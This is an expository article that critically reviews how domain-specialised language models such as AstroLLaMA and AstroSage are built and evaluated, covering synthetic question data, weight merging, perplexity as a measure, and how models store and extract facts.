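A good question would be "Do black holes in dwarf galaxies follow the same relation between mass and velocity dispersion as those in larger galaxies?" A good answer would be "Mostly. In one sample of 24 dwarf galaxies with active black holes, 21 followed it, and three in the Virgo cluster had black holes with about a tenth of the expected mass." Both make sense to someone who has never seen the abstract, and the answer includes the sample size.

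The writing model can misread the abstract. It may write that black holes in dwarf galaxies are ten times lighter than expected, when this is true of only three galaxies out of 24. It may also state as fact that the black holes are light because the galaxies lost their gas, which the astronomers only suggested. Such answers read as smoothly as correct ones, and a grading model can miss the errors.

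In question-answer pairs written from a paper, a question may be answerable only from that paper. For example, "How many of the galaxies followed the relation?" doesn't identify the sample. A model trained on enough such pairs learns to give a definite number even when the question doesn't specify which number is meant.

Finally, the writing model may add a detail from its own training, for instance that astronomers measure the dispersion within the radius that contains half the galaxy's light. The detail may well be correct, but a model whose CPT covered only abstracts may never have been trained on it, and fine-tuning a model on facts it has not already learned may make it more likely to invent others.

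For AstroSage-8B, de Haan and colleagues generated over 11 million question-and-answer pairs and had a language model score them for correctness, relevance to astronomers, overall quality and whether they could stand alone. They kept only the 8.8 million pairs with perfect scores on all four. They checked a small number of the scores by hand and found them accurate enough, but don't give an error rate. In one pair they print as a good example, the question is which three phases of galaxy formation were identified in the EAGLE simulation. An astronomer could know a lot about galaxy formation without dividing it into those three phases.

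Some of the faulty pairs stayed in the training data. After training AstroSage-70B, AstroMLab found that a "non-trivial proportion" of its question data referred to "the article" or "the text", and that the model occasionally mentions documents nobody has given it, though the group describes this as fairly rare. An earlier model had the same fault in a published example. In *AstroLLaMA-Chat*, Perkowski, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked their model what evidence there is that the universe differs from its mirror image. Its answer begins "The study provides indirect evidence", although the question mentions no study. They present the answer as a sign that the model knows recent research, but admit that some details are inaccurate.

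### From 30,000 conversations to millions

Perkowski and colleagues fine-tuned AstroLLaMA-Chat on about 30,000 conversations. GPT-4 wrote 10,356 of them from astronomy abstracts. Open Orca and UltraChat, two public collections of general instructions and dialogue, supplied 10,000 each, and the rest came from LIMA, a small, carefully chosen set. Fine-tuning took about 10 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the total training time.

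That is about one astronomy conversation for every 30 papers in the corpus, enough to show what an answer looks like but far too few to cover the literature. *AstroMLab 2* reused the set for larger models, and the fine-tuned versions did worse in conversation than Meta's own. Changing the training settings did not help, and it concluded that the data were inadequate. AstroSage-8B's 8.8 million pairs come to about 35 per paper, and its SFT used nearly as much computing time as its CPT.

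| Model | Fine-tuning data | Share on astronomy | Passes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroLLaMA-Chat | about 30,000 conversations | a third of conversations | not stated | about 10 |
| AstroSage-8B | about 2 billion tokens | largest part | 6 | 13,738 |
| AstroSage-70B, May 2025 | about 8.4 GB of text | 31% of text | 0.6 | about 13,000 |
| AstroSage-70B, October 2025 | a revised mixture | 22% of text | 2 | about 43,000 |

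For AstroSage-70B, the team changed the mixture. The largest part was now a collection from NVIDIA that includes reasoning traces, which are solutions in which a model works through a problem before it answers. *AstroSage*, by de Haan, Ting and colleagues, describes the first release in detail. In that release, reasoning traces made up about 41% of the text: 24.3% on science, 7.1% each on mathematics and code, and 2.9% general chat. Astronomy questions made up 30.8%, and OpenHermes, a set of general instructions, 19.2%. In the October release, reasoning traces fell to 22.7% and astronomy questions to 22.0%. These percentages measure file size, including prompts, so they only roughly indicate how much each part contributed to the loss.

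The change suggests that the builders wanted SFT to do something different. AstroSage-70B learned how to work through problems largely from examples outside astronomy, on the assumption that the skill would carry over. The materials-science model in *FrontierMat* (2026) relies even more on examples from outside its field. After CPT on almost 11 billion tokens, it was fine-tuned on 133,000 examples, of which only 23,000, or 17%, concern materials.

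### Merging two sets of weights

After SFT, AstroSage-8B did worse than Meta's instruct model on five of six general tests. De Haan and colleagues had expected this, since Meta's fine-tuning data probably far exceed what an academic group can assemble. Model merging let them benefit from those data without having them. It combines the weights of two or more models of the same architecture into one model, without further training.

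The simplest merge is a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights. We can picture a model's weights as one long arrow in a space with billions of dimensions. The average of two arrows that point in different directions is shorter than the originals. For two arrows of length 1 at right angles, the halfway point has a length of only 0.71. Spherical interpolation avoids this by moving along the arc between them:

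$$\theta(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1 + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_2 .$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two arrows, and $t$ runs from 0 (the first model) to 1 (the second). Programs usually apply the formula to each matrix separately. When two models come from the same base model, the angle is often so small that the result is almost the same as an average. At 5 degrees, averaging shortens the arrow by about 0.1%. The formula combines only two models at a time, whereas the first release of AstroSage-70B combined four.

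Both AstroSage models used another method, DARE-TIES, which combines changes to the weights instead of the weights themselves. It calculates these changes by subtracting the weights of a reference model from those of each model being merged. For AstroSage-70B, the reference was the model after CPT and before SFT. The two merged models were the fine-tuned AstroSage, with a share of 85%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 instruct model, with 15%.

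DARE then deletes changes at random. A setting called the density sets the fraction to keep, which was 0.9 for AstroSage and 0.5 for Meta's model. The program divides the remaining changes by the density to keep their average effect the same. The idea is that fine-tuning spreads its effect over many small changes, most of which a model can do without, and that fewer changes mean fewer conflicts between the two models. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used DARE to remove 80% of the changes when merging models specialized in mathematics, coding and three other areas.

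TIES resolves the remaining conflicts, where one model has raised a weight and the other has lowered it, so adding the two changes would partly cancel both. The program multiplies each change by its model's share, sums the results, and discards any change whose sign differs from that of the sum. It adds what is left to the reference weight.

Suppose a weight is 0.200 in the reference model, 0.218 in the fine-tuned AstroSage and 0.190 in Meta's model. The changes are +0.018 and −0.010. If both survive the random deletion, dividing by the densities makes them +0.020 and −0.020, and multiplying by the shares gives +0.017 and −0.003. The positive change is now larger, so the program drops the negative one, and the merged weight is 0.217. DARE deletes AstroSage's change one time in ten. If Meta's survives in that case, the merged weight is 0.197.

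The 85/15 figures come from the paper by de Haan and colleagues. AstroMLab's model card for the same release lists 70% and 30%, with a density of 0.7 for AstroSage, and 67,000 GPU-hours of SFT instead of 43,000. Anyone rebuilding the model would need to find out which recipe is right.

### Who gets the credit

Merging AstroSage-8B with Meta's instruct model, weighted at 25%, restored much of the performance it had lost on general tests, except in following detailed instructions. The merge also made it better at long conversations and raised its score on astronomy questions. The astronomy gain is odd if Meta's model had no special training in the subject.

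To find out why, De Haan and colleagues ran a control in which they fine-tuned the pre-merge model on multiple-choice questions unrelated to astronomy, using the astronomy test's output format. It reached almost the same astronomy score as the merged model when both had to answer in that format. The merge had apparently made the model better at giving answers, without teaching it any astronomy.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what CPT contributed. Let $B$ be the weights of Meta's base model, $C$ the change from CPT, $S$ the change from SFT, and $M$ the change that Meta made to turn its base model into its instruct model. Leaving aside the discarded signs, AstroSage-70B's weights are on average

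$$\theta = B + 0.85\,(C+S) + 0.15\,M .$$

The merge therefore shrinks the change from CPT by 15% and adds Meta's training. Comparing the finished model with Meta's measures the combined effect of CPT, SFT and the merge. Isolating the effect of CPT would require a second model that skips CPT but goes through the same SFT and merge, and the AstroSage papers report no such model.

The stages after continued pretraining (CPT) can matter a good deal. Both releases of AstroSage-70B had the same 2.5 passes of CPT, but the model's multiple-choice score rose from 86.2% to 89.0% after the team changed the fine-tuning and the merge. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, since the team had removed 579 unsuitable questions in the meantime.

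### New knowledge or better access to old

Zeng and Huang offer some evidence on whether SFT adds facts to a model or mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. The evidence comes from models trained on statistics, and it does not quite support their own interpretation. They compared three ways of building a model with 3 billion weights. The first started with Meta's base model and applied CPT on statistics text, SFT on mathematics and statistics questions, and then preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The second added general instruction training between CPT and SFT. The third skipped CPT and started with Meta's instruct model.

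The base model answered 75 of the 287 exam questions correctly, and its score was the same after CPT and after SFT. Neither of the first two routes changed the score by more than one question at any stage. The instruct model started at 108 and ended at 119.

Zeng and Huang conclude that CPT gave the model a shallow familiarity with the vocabulary of statistics and no usable skill. That may be right for their CPT, which used only about 7,500 entries from papers and 1,200 definitions. But a score that stays at 75 through such different kinds of training is suspicious. The test required a single-letter answer and gave no worked examples, so a base model that chose the same letter nearly every time would score about the same at each stage, regardless of what it had learned. The third route started from a different model and also dropped CPT, so the study can't show what CPT would do for a model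 that already answers questions.

After Meta's general instruction training, the instruct model answered 33 more questions correctly than the base model. All the statistics training that followed added 11, and it is doubtful that even those reflect new knowledge. One version of the instruct model, trained for a single pass on only school mathematics problems, answered six more questions correctly. Another, trained for a single pass on statistical definitions, worked statistics problems and model answers, gained three. With one run each and so few questions, the order could easily reverse. Still, the result is more consistent with the view that SFT brings out existing ability than with Zeng and Huang's claim that it injected statistical knowledge.

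The specialisation also reduced the share of school mathematics problems the model solved, from 64.4% for the instruct model to 58.8% for the final model. A last round of fine-tuning on questions from a statistics forum and a database of statistical concepts lowered all three test scores when it ran for a full pass, but did little harm when Zeng and Huang stopped it after 150 updates.

Some apparent gains in knowledge come from a change in the model's default interpretation of a question. When asked what "stacking" is, de Haan's cosmosage explained how astronomers add up images of an object to bring out faint features, while ChatGPT described a way of combining machine-learning models. ChatGPT had very probably learned the astronomical meaning too, and would have given it if the question had mentioned telescopes.

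A model may not retain a fact it was trained on. The AstroSage-8B data also included questions about the papers' titles, dates, arXiv numbers and first authors, so that users could refer to papers in conversation. After six passes, the model could not reliably name a paper's first author from its arXiv number. De Haan and colleagues suggest a higher learning rate or more passes. The pairing of arXiv number and author is arbitrary, and a physical relation that fits with much else in the literature may be easier to learn.

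At 35 question-answer pairs per paper, SFT is in effect a second reading of the literature, and the AstroSage team did not test whether it would work better before training on the papers than after. AstroMLab finds that AstroSage-70B, which trained on question data from the same project, is strongest on topics that about five or more papers discuss. This suggests that a few dozen questions are not enough to teach the contents of a paper, since the model should otherwise have done as well on topics with only one paper.

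## What a fall in perplexity shows

Prediction is the easiest of the five tests to run, because it needs no questions and no grader. A group runs its model over abstracts or papers from the field and computes the perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{L}.$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 9 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. CPT usually lowers perplexity on the field's own text. But the average covers every token, so a lower perplexity alone doesn't show which tokens the model now predicts better.

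Suppose an abstract has 200 tokens, of which 190 are ordinary words and ten carry the facts, such as the digits of a slope. The model's loss is 2.0 on each ordinary token, which means that it gives the true token a probability of about 14%. Its loss on each of the other ten is 6.0, a probability of about one in 400. The average loss is (190 × 2.0 + 10 × 6.0)/200 = 2.2, and the perplexity is $e^{2.2}$, or about 9.0. If CPT lowers the loss on the ordinary tokens to 1.6 and leaves the loss on the other ten unchanged, the average falls to 1.82 and the perplexity falls by almost a third, to about 6.2, although the model has learned none of the facts.

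Suppose instead that the model learns all ten facts so well that their loss falls to zero, while the loss on ordinary tokens stays at 2.0. Perplexity falls by 26%, to 6.7. Learning the facts lowers perplexity by more than their share of the text would suggest, because the model starts out so bad at predicting them. But in this abstract, even perfect knowledge of the facts could not produce the whole drop of a third. Real text doesn't divide cleanly into these two kinds of token. For example, predicting "dispersion" after "stellar velocity" takes knowledge of both vocabulary and astronomy.

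### AstroLLaMA's 30%

The numbers in the example are close to those for AstroLLaMA in 2023. LLaMA-2's average perplexity on astronomy abstracts fell from nearly 10 to 6.55 after almost three passes of CPT. Nguyen and colleagues give the reduction as both 30% and 32.5%. A 32.5% reduction corresponds to a fall in average loss of 0.39 per token, compared with 0.38 in the example.

This result may not be for unseen text. The team set aside 20% of the abstracts for testing, but they define perplexity using the training loss, and their curve shows perplexity on the training text. Memorisation may therefore explain some of the improvement, though probably not much after only three passes.

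One of the completions they print suggests what the model had learned. The original abstract reports the discovery of 13 stars in the Magellanic Stream, a ribbon of gas that trails two small galaxies near the Milky Way. Given the opening sentences, AstroLLaMA continued with real sky surveys, 46,000 candidate stars and a new stellar stream at a distance of 32.2 ± 0.5 kiloparsecs. It put numbers, error bars and an acronym where an astronomer would, but made up the results. The completion is weak evidence for the understanding of astronomy that Nguyen and colleagues saw in it. It is also weak evidence of ignorance, because no astronomer could have guessed the 13 stars from the opening either.

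### Physics abstracts and a control that was not quite one

Varying the training text is one way to find out what lowers perplexity. In *FeynTune* (2025, revised 2026), Richmond, Papageorgakis and colleagues did this for high-energy theory, the branch of physics that includes string theory. They assembled ten collections of arXiv abstracts and trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on each, for a total of 20 models. One version had LoRA's added matrices throughout the network, while the other had them only in three of the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. The table gives the perplexity of some of these models on high-energy theory abstracts held out from training.

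| Training abstracts | Size of collection | LoRA throughout | LoRA in attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | – | 11.20 | 11.20 |
| High-energy theory | 105,384 | 10.32 | 10.04 |
| High-energy theory and neighbouring physics | 301,293 | 9.83 | 10.02 |
| High-energy theory, biology and computer science | 301,293 | 9.93 | 10.00 |
| Neighbouring physics only | 195,909 | 11.38 | 10.62 |
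| Neighbouring physics only | 105,384 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

The models trained on biology and computer science beat the base model on physics abstracts by about 11%, but their training data also included all the high-energy theory abstracts. Richmond and colleagues did not train a model on biology and computer science alone, so this result doesn't show that abstracts from any scientific field would improve performance on physics.

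With LoRA applied throughout the model, adding some 196,000 abstracts to the high-energy theory training data lowered the perplexity from 10.32 to 9.83 when they came from neighbouring physics, and to 9.93 when they came from biology and computer science. The subject of the extra abstracts hardly mattered, so the model is unlikely to have learned much physics from them. It may have learned more about how scientists write abstracts. It also went through more updates on more varied text, which may have reduced overfitting. With LoRA applied only to attention, the extra abstracts made no clear difference.

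Only the models trained on neighbouring physics, meaning particle phenomenology and general relativity, had no high-energy theory in their new training text. With LoRA in attention only, their perplexity fell about half as much as that of the model trained on high-energy theory itself, so about half of the drop did not depend on the field's own abstracts. We can't attribute that half to style alone, because these fields share theories as well as phrases. The result also depends heavily on the training settings. With LoRA throughout, training on the same abstracts made prediction slightly or clearly worse than the base model's.

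All these drops are much smaller than AstroLLaMA's. A likely reason is that Llama's original training text already included arXiv abstracts, as Richmond and colleagues point out. Their figures are also not directly comparable with AstroLLaMA's, because they compute a perplexity for each abstract and average the results. For two equally long abstracts with perplexities of 5 and 20, averaging the perplexities gives 12.5, whereas taking the exponential of the average loss gives 10. The two base models also split text into different tokens, which changes the perplexity even if the predictions are equally good.

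Three experienced physicists then rated completions of 25 abstracts on a scale from 1 to 10. The base model averaged 3.75, the models with LoRA in attention only 4.92, and those with LoRA throughout 5.43. Four commercial models, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged 7.50. The raters agreed only moderately, with scores within one point of each other about half the time. Even so, their ranking conflicts with the ranking by perplexity, in which the models with LoRA in attention only mostly did better. The physicists also preferred the models trained only on neighbouring areas of physics to the base model, including those that predicted the abstracts no better.

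Some of the gain over the base model came from learning where an abstract ends. Llama often repeated itself or continued past the end of the abstract with an invented author, submission date and file size, as on an arXiv page. The specialised models no longer did this. They used technical terms in sensible contexts, but Richmond and colleagues describe their factual accuracy as limited, which they attribute to training only on abstracts. In an example based on a paper by one of the team, ChatGPT's continuation came close to the argument of the proof, while two specialised models brought in related topics from the same area of string theory.

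Another example shows a plausible but wrong guess. The team's program had accidentally cut an abstract by the string theorist Joseph Polchinski after "written with S.", where the next word should have been "Chaudhuri". Every specialised model continued with a real string theorist whose first name begins with S. Six of them gave Stephen Shenker, as did all four commercial models. That guess requires some knowledge of string theory, but someone who knows the field's researchers and not this particular set of lectures might well make it too.

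### Perplexity halves and exam scores stay put

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tracked perplexity and exam scores during the same training run. They trained a model with only 100 million weights on general text and then on roughly 1.6 billion tokens of medical text. The model's perplexity on held-out text fell from 27.3 to 13.62 between steps 1,000 and 25,000 of the medical stage.

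The model's exam scores barely changed. On four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it scored 26.5% before medical training and 26.7% after 20,000 steps of it (guessing would give 25%). On the medical questions in MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, it went from 29.3% to 29.7%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model learned medical language without storing facts it could retrieve, and that perplexity is unreliable for choosing between versions of such a model.

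They also checked whether the medical stage had taught the model something that would show only after fine-tuning. After training on exam questions, the model scored 33.9% on the entrance exams with the medical stage and 32.8% without it, but on the MMLU questions it scored lower with the medical stage, at 29.7% against 31.1%. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. Fine-tuning on questions had helped far more than the medical text. After one more round of training, the model reached 34.9% on the entrance exams, more than any of the larger models in the comparison, so the exam was not entirely beyond a model of this size.

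This result is hard to generalise to the models that scientists use. AstroLLaMA has 67 times as many weights, and Rahman's group think a lack of capacity limits their model's recall. A larger model might store many more facts for the same fall in perplexity. The medical text also came from general web pages chosen for their similarity to exam questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about training on papers. It does show that perplexity can halve while exam scores stay flat, and work on German medical text likewise suggests that a model learns style before facts.

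### Perplexity during CPT on arXiv fields

Llama-2-7B, a model of more usual size, behaved in a related way. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) trained it on papers from 12 fields, one field after another, starting with the field least similar to artificial intelligence and moving towards the most similar. During training, they used perplexity and a test of their own to measure how well the model knew artificial intelligence.

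One test scores a model only on the field's technical terms. A program finds sentences about a topic, cuts each one just before a technical term, and checks where the true term ranks in the model's list of possible next tokens. For example, a sentence about reinforcement learning is cut after "the use of an Experience", and the model should continue with "Replay". The higher the model ranks the right token, the better it scores.

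Sharma and colleagues judged both measures against a reference set of sentence completions written by Claude. For artificial intelligence, they also compiled 281 completions by hand from a textbook, and the two sets largely agreed on how six models compared (correlation 0.91). During the continued pretraining run, the ranks of the technical terms followed the reference scores, but perplexity showed no clear correlation with those scores. Sharma and colleagues call perplexity an "uncalibrated and often misleading" guide to what a model knows.

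In the same paper, however, perplexity agreed well with the reference when the team compared six unrelated base models. This is probably because a stronger general model tends to predict everything better, including facts, while CPT can improve predictions for some kinds of token and harm them for others. Perplexity may therefore be a fair way to choose a base model, even if it is a poor test of whether CPT has worked.

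The alternative test also has a weakness. A model can complete a fixed phrase such as "experience replay" without knowing what the technique does. Leaving out ordinary words makes the test more specific to the field, but it still mostly tests vocabulary. The reference also consists of completions, so it may share this bias.

Even an average taken only over facts could mislead, because perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a new model is more confident than an old one but not sufficiently more accurate, the old one will have the better perplexity. Suppose that two models each choose between two possible answers. Model A is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8, so its perplexity is 1.65. Model B is right 85% of the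 time but always gives its choice 0.99. Model B knows more, but its perplexity is worse, at 2.01, because it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01 whenever it is wrong.

They also prove a more general result for a broad class of models with the usual transformer design. If such a model predicts at least one text accurately and confidently, there must be another text that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. The proof doesn't imply that such texts are common in scientific papers.

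### A true abstract against an altered one

These objections all apply to perplexity as a single number for a body of text. A different test compares the perplexities of two versions of the same abstract, one with the true result and one with a false one. Most of the words are the same in both, so style has little effect on the difference in perplexity.

The 200-token abstract shows why. Suppose that someone changes its ten fact tokens to state the opposite result, and that the model finds the false version slightly more likely, with a loss of 5.5 on those tokens instead of 6.0. The perplexity is 9.0 for the true version and 8.8 for the false one, so the model prefers the false one. If CPT improves only the ordinary tokens, the figures become 6.2 and 6.0, and the model still chooses wrongly. It would choose correctly if CPT also lowered the loss on the true facts to 4.0, which brings the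 true version down to 5.6. (The cancellation isn't exact in practice, because changing a word also affects the predictions for the words after it.)

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench, built on this principle. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and changed the results but not the background or methods. They might turn "decreases" into "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions, then make any other edits needed to keep the abstract coherent. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and random guessing would be right half the time.

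The language models averaged 81.4%. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, and 66.2% on the items where they rated their own expertise highest. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the altered results, so they must have used the rest of the abstract. They also did worse when the surrounding sentences came from other studies in the same subfield, which suggests that details specific to the study helped. A check for memorised text found no sign that the models had seen the abstracts before.

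This is good evidence that lower perplexity can reflect content, in this case a sense of which result is likely given the methods. The experts' low score shows how hard that is to judge from an abstract. A model could do well by picking up regularities across thousands of studies without being able to state any of their findings. Low perplexity on a document doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it.

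Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, asked how little training such a sense requires. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. It scored 63%, about the same as the experts, when its token vocabulary was built from neuroscience text, which keeps more technical terms whole. It did worse with GPT-2's usual vocabulary. A GPT-2 already trained on web text reached 63.5% after further training on the same papers.

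The model trained from scratch learned only from the neuroscience literature. It is almost as small as MedLLM, which barely beat guessing on medical exams. The fields and tests differ too much to compare the two models directly, but a small model may learn patterns from papers that an exam does not reveal. The neuroscience model matched the experts, but this is a modest result because both scored only about 13 points above chance.

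In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) reversed the order of the characters in each paper and trained GPT-2 models on the result. These models had higher perplexities than the normal ones but did just as well on BrainBench. The two uses of perplexity therefore seem to be separable, since a model can predict the text less well overall and still be as good at telling true results from false ones.

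A follow-up by some of the same researchers found faults in that comparison. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, point out that the earlier models lacked a token to mark the start of a text, and that the reversed models used their own vocabulary, so the perplexities were not comparable. They also prove that a perfect model would have the same perplexity in either direction. For a two-word text, this is the ordinary rule for joint probabilities:

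$$p(\text{black})\,p(\text{hole}\mid\text{black}) = p(\text{hole})\,p(\text{black}\mid\text{hole}).$$

They then trained new forward and backward models that all used the same vocabulary, this time reversing the order of the tokens. The forward models still had slightly lower perplexities, and the gap grew with model size, but neither direction was significantly better at choosing the true result on BrainBench. A difference in perplexity still brought no measurable difference in performance, but this is a weaker form of the earlier finding because the perplexity difference, though consistent, was small.

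### What CPT adds on the paired test

Luo and colleagues used LoRA to train Mistral-7B, an open general model, further on the 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. Its perplexity on the true abstracts shifted strongly, which they take as a sign that it had specialised in neuroscience. Its score on BrainBench rose by 3%, which is five or six of the 200 abstracts, so the original model could already do most of what the specialised one could on this test.

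Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment*, found much the same with a newer model. They used LoRA to train Ministral-3 8B on the wastewater literature to make BioWater, then tested both models on 100 abstracts published between March and June 2026, after the models' training text ends. Thirty human experts scored about 77%, the base model about 88% and BioWater about 92%. A difference of four abstracts in 100 could easily be luck. Even if BioWater got everything right that its base model did, plus four more, all four differences would go the same way one time in eight by chance alone.

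Both specialised models improved, so further training may well have added some content, but the gains were small compared with the base models' existing lead over the experts. It is still unclear whether AstroLLaMA gained any, because a 30% fall in perplexity on astronomy abstracts could come with a large improvement on such a test or none. The weights of AstroLLaMA and LLaMA-2 are public, so astronomers could test both models by altering the results in a few hundred abstracts from after July 2023, when AstroLLaMA's training text ends.

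## How a fact in a paper becomes an answer

A model can recite a sentence and still fail a question about it, because next-token training rewards only accurate prediction of the text. In the invented abstract on dwarf galaxies, the finding that three of them have unusually light black holes follows a passage about velocity dispersions, a sample of 24 and a known relation. The model learns to predict "a tenth of the mass" from everything before it. It can link the low mass to dwarf galaxies in the Virgo cluster or to the exact wording of the passage, and the loss is the same either way. A question such as "Where have astronomers found dwarf galaxies with very light black holes?" repeats few of those words, so only the link to the galaxies helps the model answer it.

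A model has stored a fact if it can reproduce the text that states it. It can extract the fact if it can also answer a question about it that is worded differently from that text. The two are hard to tell apart using real papers, because when a model answers correctly, its training data may have included nearly the same question from a web page.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They used a program to make up 100,000 people, each with a unique name and a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer, plus the city of the employer's headquarters. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one fact per sentence. It chose each sentence from about 50 templates but kept the facts in the same order, so the birth date always came first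 and the employer fifth.

They trained a small model with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on these biographies until it predicted the start of each fact with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it about the other half. The model had trained on the biographies of that second half, but not on any questions about them.

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers |
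|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different wording | 41% |
| Five, in the same wording but with the sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, in different wording and shuffled | 96.6% |

More than half of the correct answers in the top row were birth dates, which come straight after the name. A model with 682 million weights also failed, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until it reached the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works for Meta", which is true but doesn't help answer a question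 that gives only the person's name. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six facts right after the person's name. The person's name was the only thing that always came before the employer, so the model linked the employer to it.

A finding that appears in a single abstract is like a person with a single biography. Allen-Zhu and Li raised a model's accuracy on questions about such people from 4.4% to 86.8% without changing the text about them. They added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. In astronomy, results that hundreds of papers discuss might similarly teach a model how to store results that appear only once. But AstroSage-70B is strongest on topics with about five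 or more papers, which suggests that such help has limits.

These experiments date from 2023 and used models with no knowledge beyond the biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the design and also treats varied wording as necessary for a model to learn facts rather than just memorise text. Later work found less extreme results in larger models that had already been trained on general text. These models could answer some questions after training on a single wording, and paraphrasing did not always help.

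### Facts that a model learns in one direction

Different wordings of a fact can still put its parts in the same order. If every sentence about a person starts with the name, the model learns to go from the name to the employer, but a question may give the employer and ask for the name.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They worded each of 30 facts in 30 ways, always putting the description before the name. The model then named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. It also failed to reverse facts written with the name first, giving the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models could easily make the same inference when the fact was in the prompt.

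Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities, but given the parent's name, it identified the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each name came first in GPT-4's training text.

The usual explanation for the reversal curse, given in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), is that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a model to predict B after A but doesn't directly train it to predict A after B. Likewise, an abstract that names a galaxy and then gives its black hole's mass helps a model answer questions about that galaxy, but not "Which galaxy has a black hole of this mass?"

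Since 2023, researchers have found several partial remedies. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact, which doubles the number of training tokens. They point out that more text from the web doesn't solve the problem, because rare facts remain rare in any corpus. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions, up from almost none.

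In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, on ordinary next-token prediction. It still reversed almost no facts correctly, even when many of the other facts appeared in both orders. They then preceded each full sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, so that the model had to fill in earlier words from later ones. With this change, it reversed 45% of the facts about invented celebrities. When they never hid the name, the score fell to zero. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more alike than unrelated facts, so it had probably learned each direction separately.

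### Questions before documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, 2024) tested the standard recipe of documents followed by questions. They used LLaMA-2 and the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about events and works of 2023, most of which the model could not have known. A language model wrote roughly five questions for each article. The test set was 256 articles about films, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

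Before this training, the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 answered 9.5% of the questions. After ten passes over the test articles, its perplexity on them was close to 1, the lowest possible value, and it answered 27.6%. Fine-tuning on questions about other films raised this to 30.3%. The original model scored 72.2% when given the right article in the prompt, so both stages of training together produced only about a third of the improvement that came from supplying the article.

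One possible reason is that a sentence in an article can depend on earlier ones. In the middle of the article on *Oppenheimer*, for example, a sentence names the editor without repeating the film's title. To store the fact usefully, the model has to connect the editor with a title that appeared several sentences earlier. Abstracts are full of such sentences. For instance, "The other three have black holes with about a tenth of the mass" makes no sense without the sentences before it.

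Jiang and colleagues therefore reversed the order, so that the model would learn what people ask before it trained on new articles. In their best method, the model trained on questions about 1,720 other film articles, then on the same questions together with those articles, and only then on the test articles. It answered 48.1% of the test questions, compared with 30.3% for the standard order. For the model with 70 billion weights, a slightly simpler variant of the method raised the score from 46.4% to 62.7%.

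They also tested whether the standard recipe failed because fine-tuning made the model forget the articles. Mixing the test articles into the fine-tuning left the score at 30.2%, so forgetting was not the cause. Giving more weight to the tokens that later served as answers did not help either. Mixing all the questions and articles together raised the score to 39.4%. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that mixing helped much more, with 86.6% of answers correct even for people with only one biography, though their model seemed to learn facts from the questions first and only later connect them with the biographies.

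Part of the gain came because the practice questions resembled the test questions. Training on questions about who edited one film helps a model pick out the same kind of fact from an article about another. With practice questions about other subjects, the score was 36.9%, still well above the 23.6% for the standard order under the same conditions. On 93 questions that real users had asked Google, the gain was smaller, from 21.5% to 29.0%.

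Jiang's results are a good reason to try this order on models like AstroSage. However, film articles consist mostly of names and dates, while an answer about astrophysics often has to include a condition or an uncertainty.

### EntiGraph, step by step

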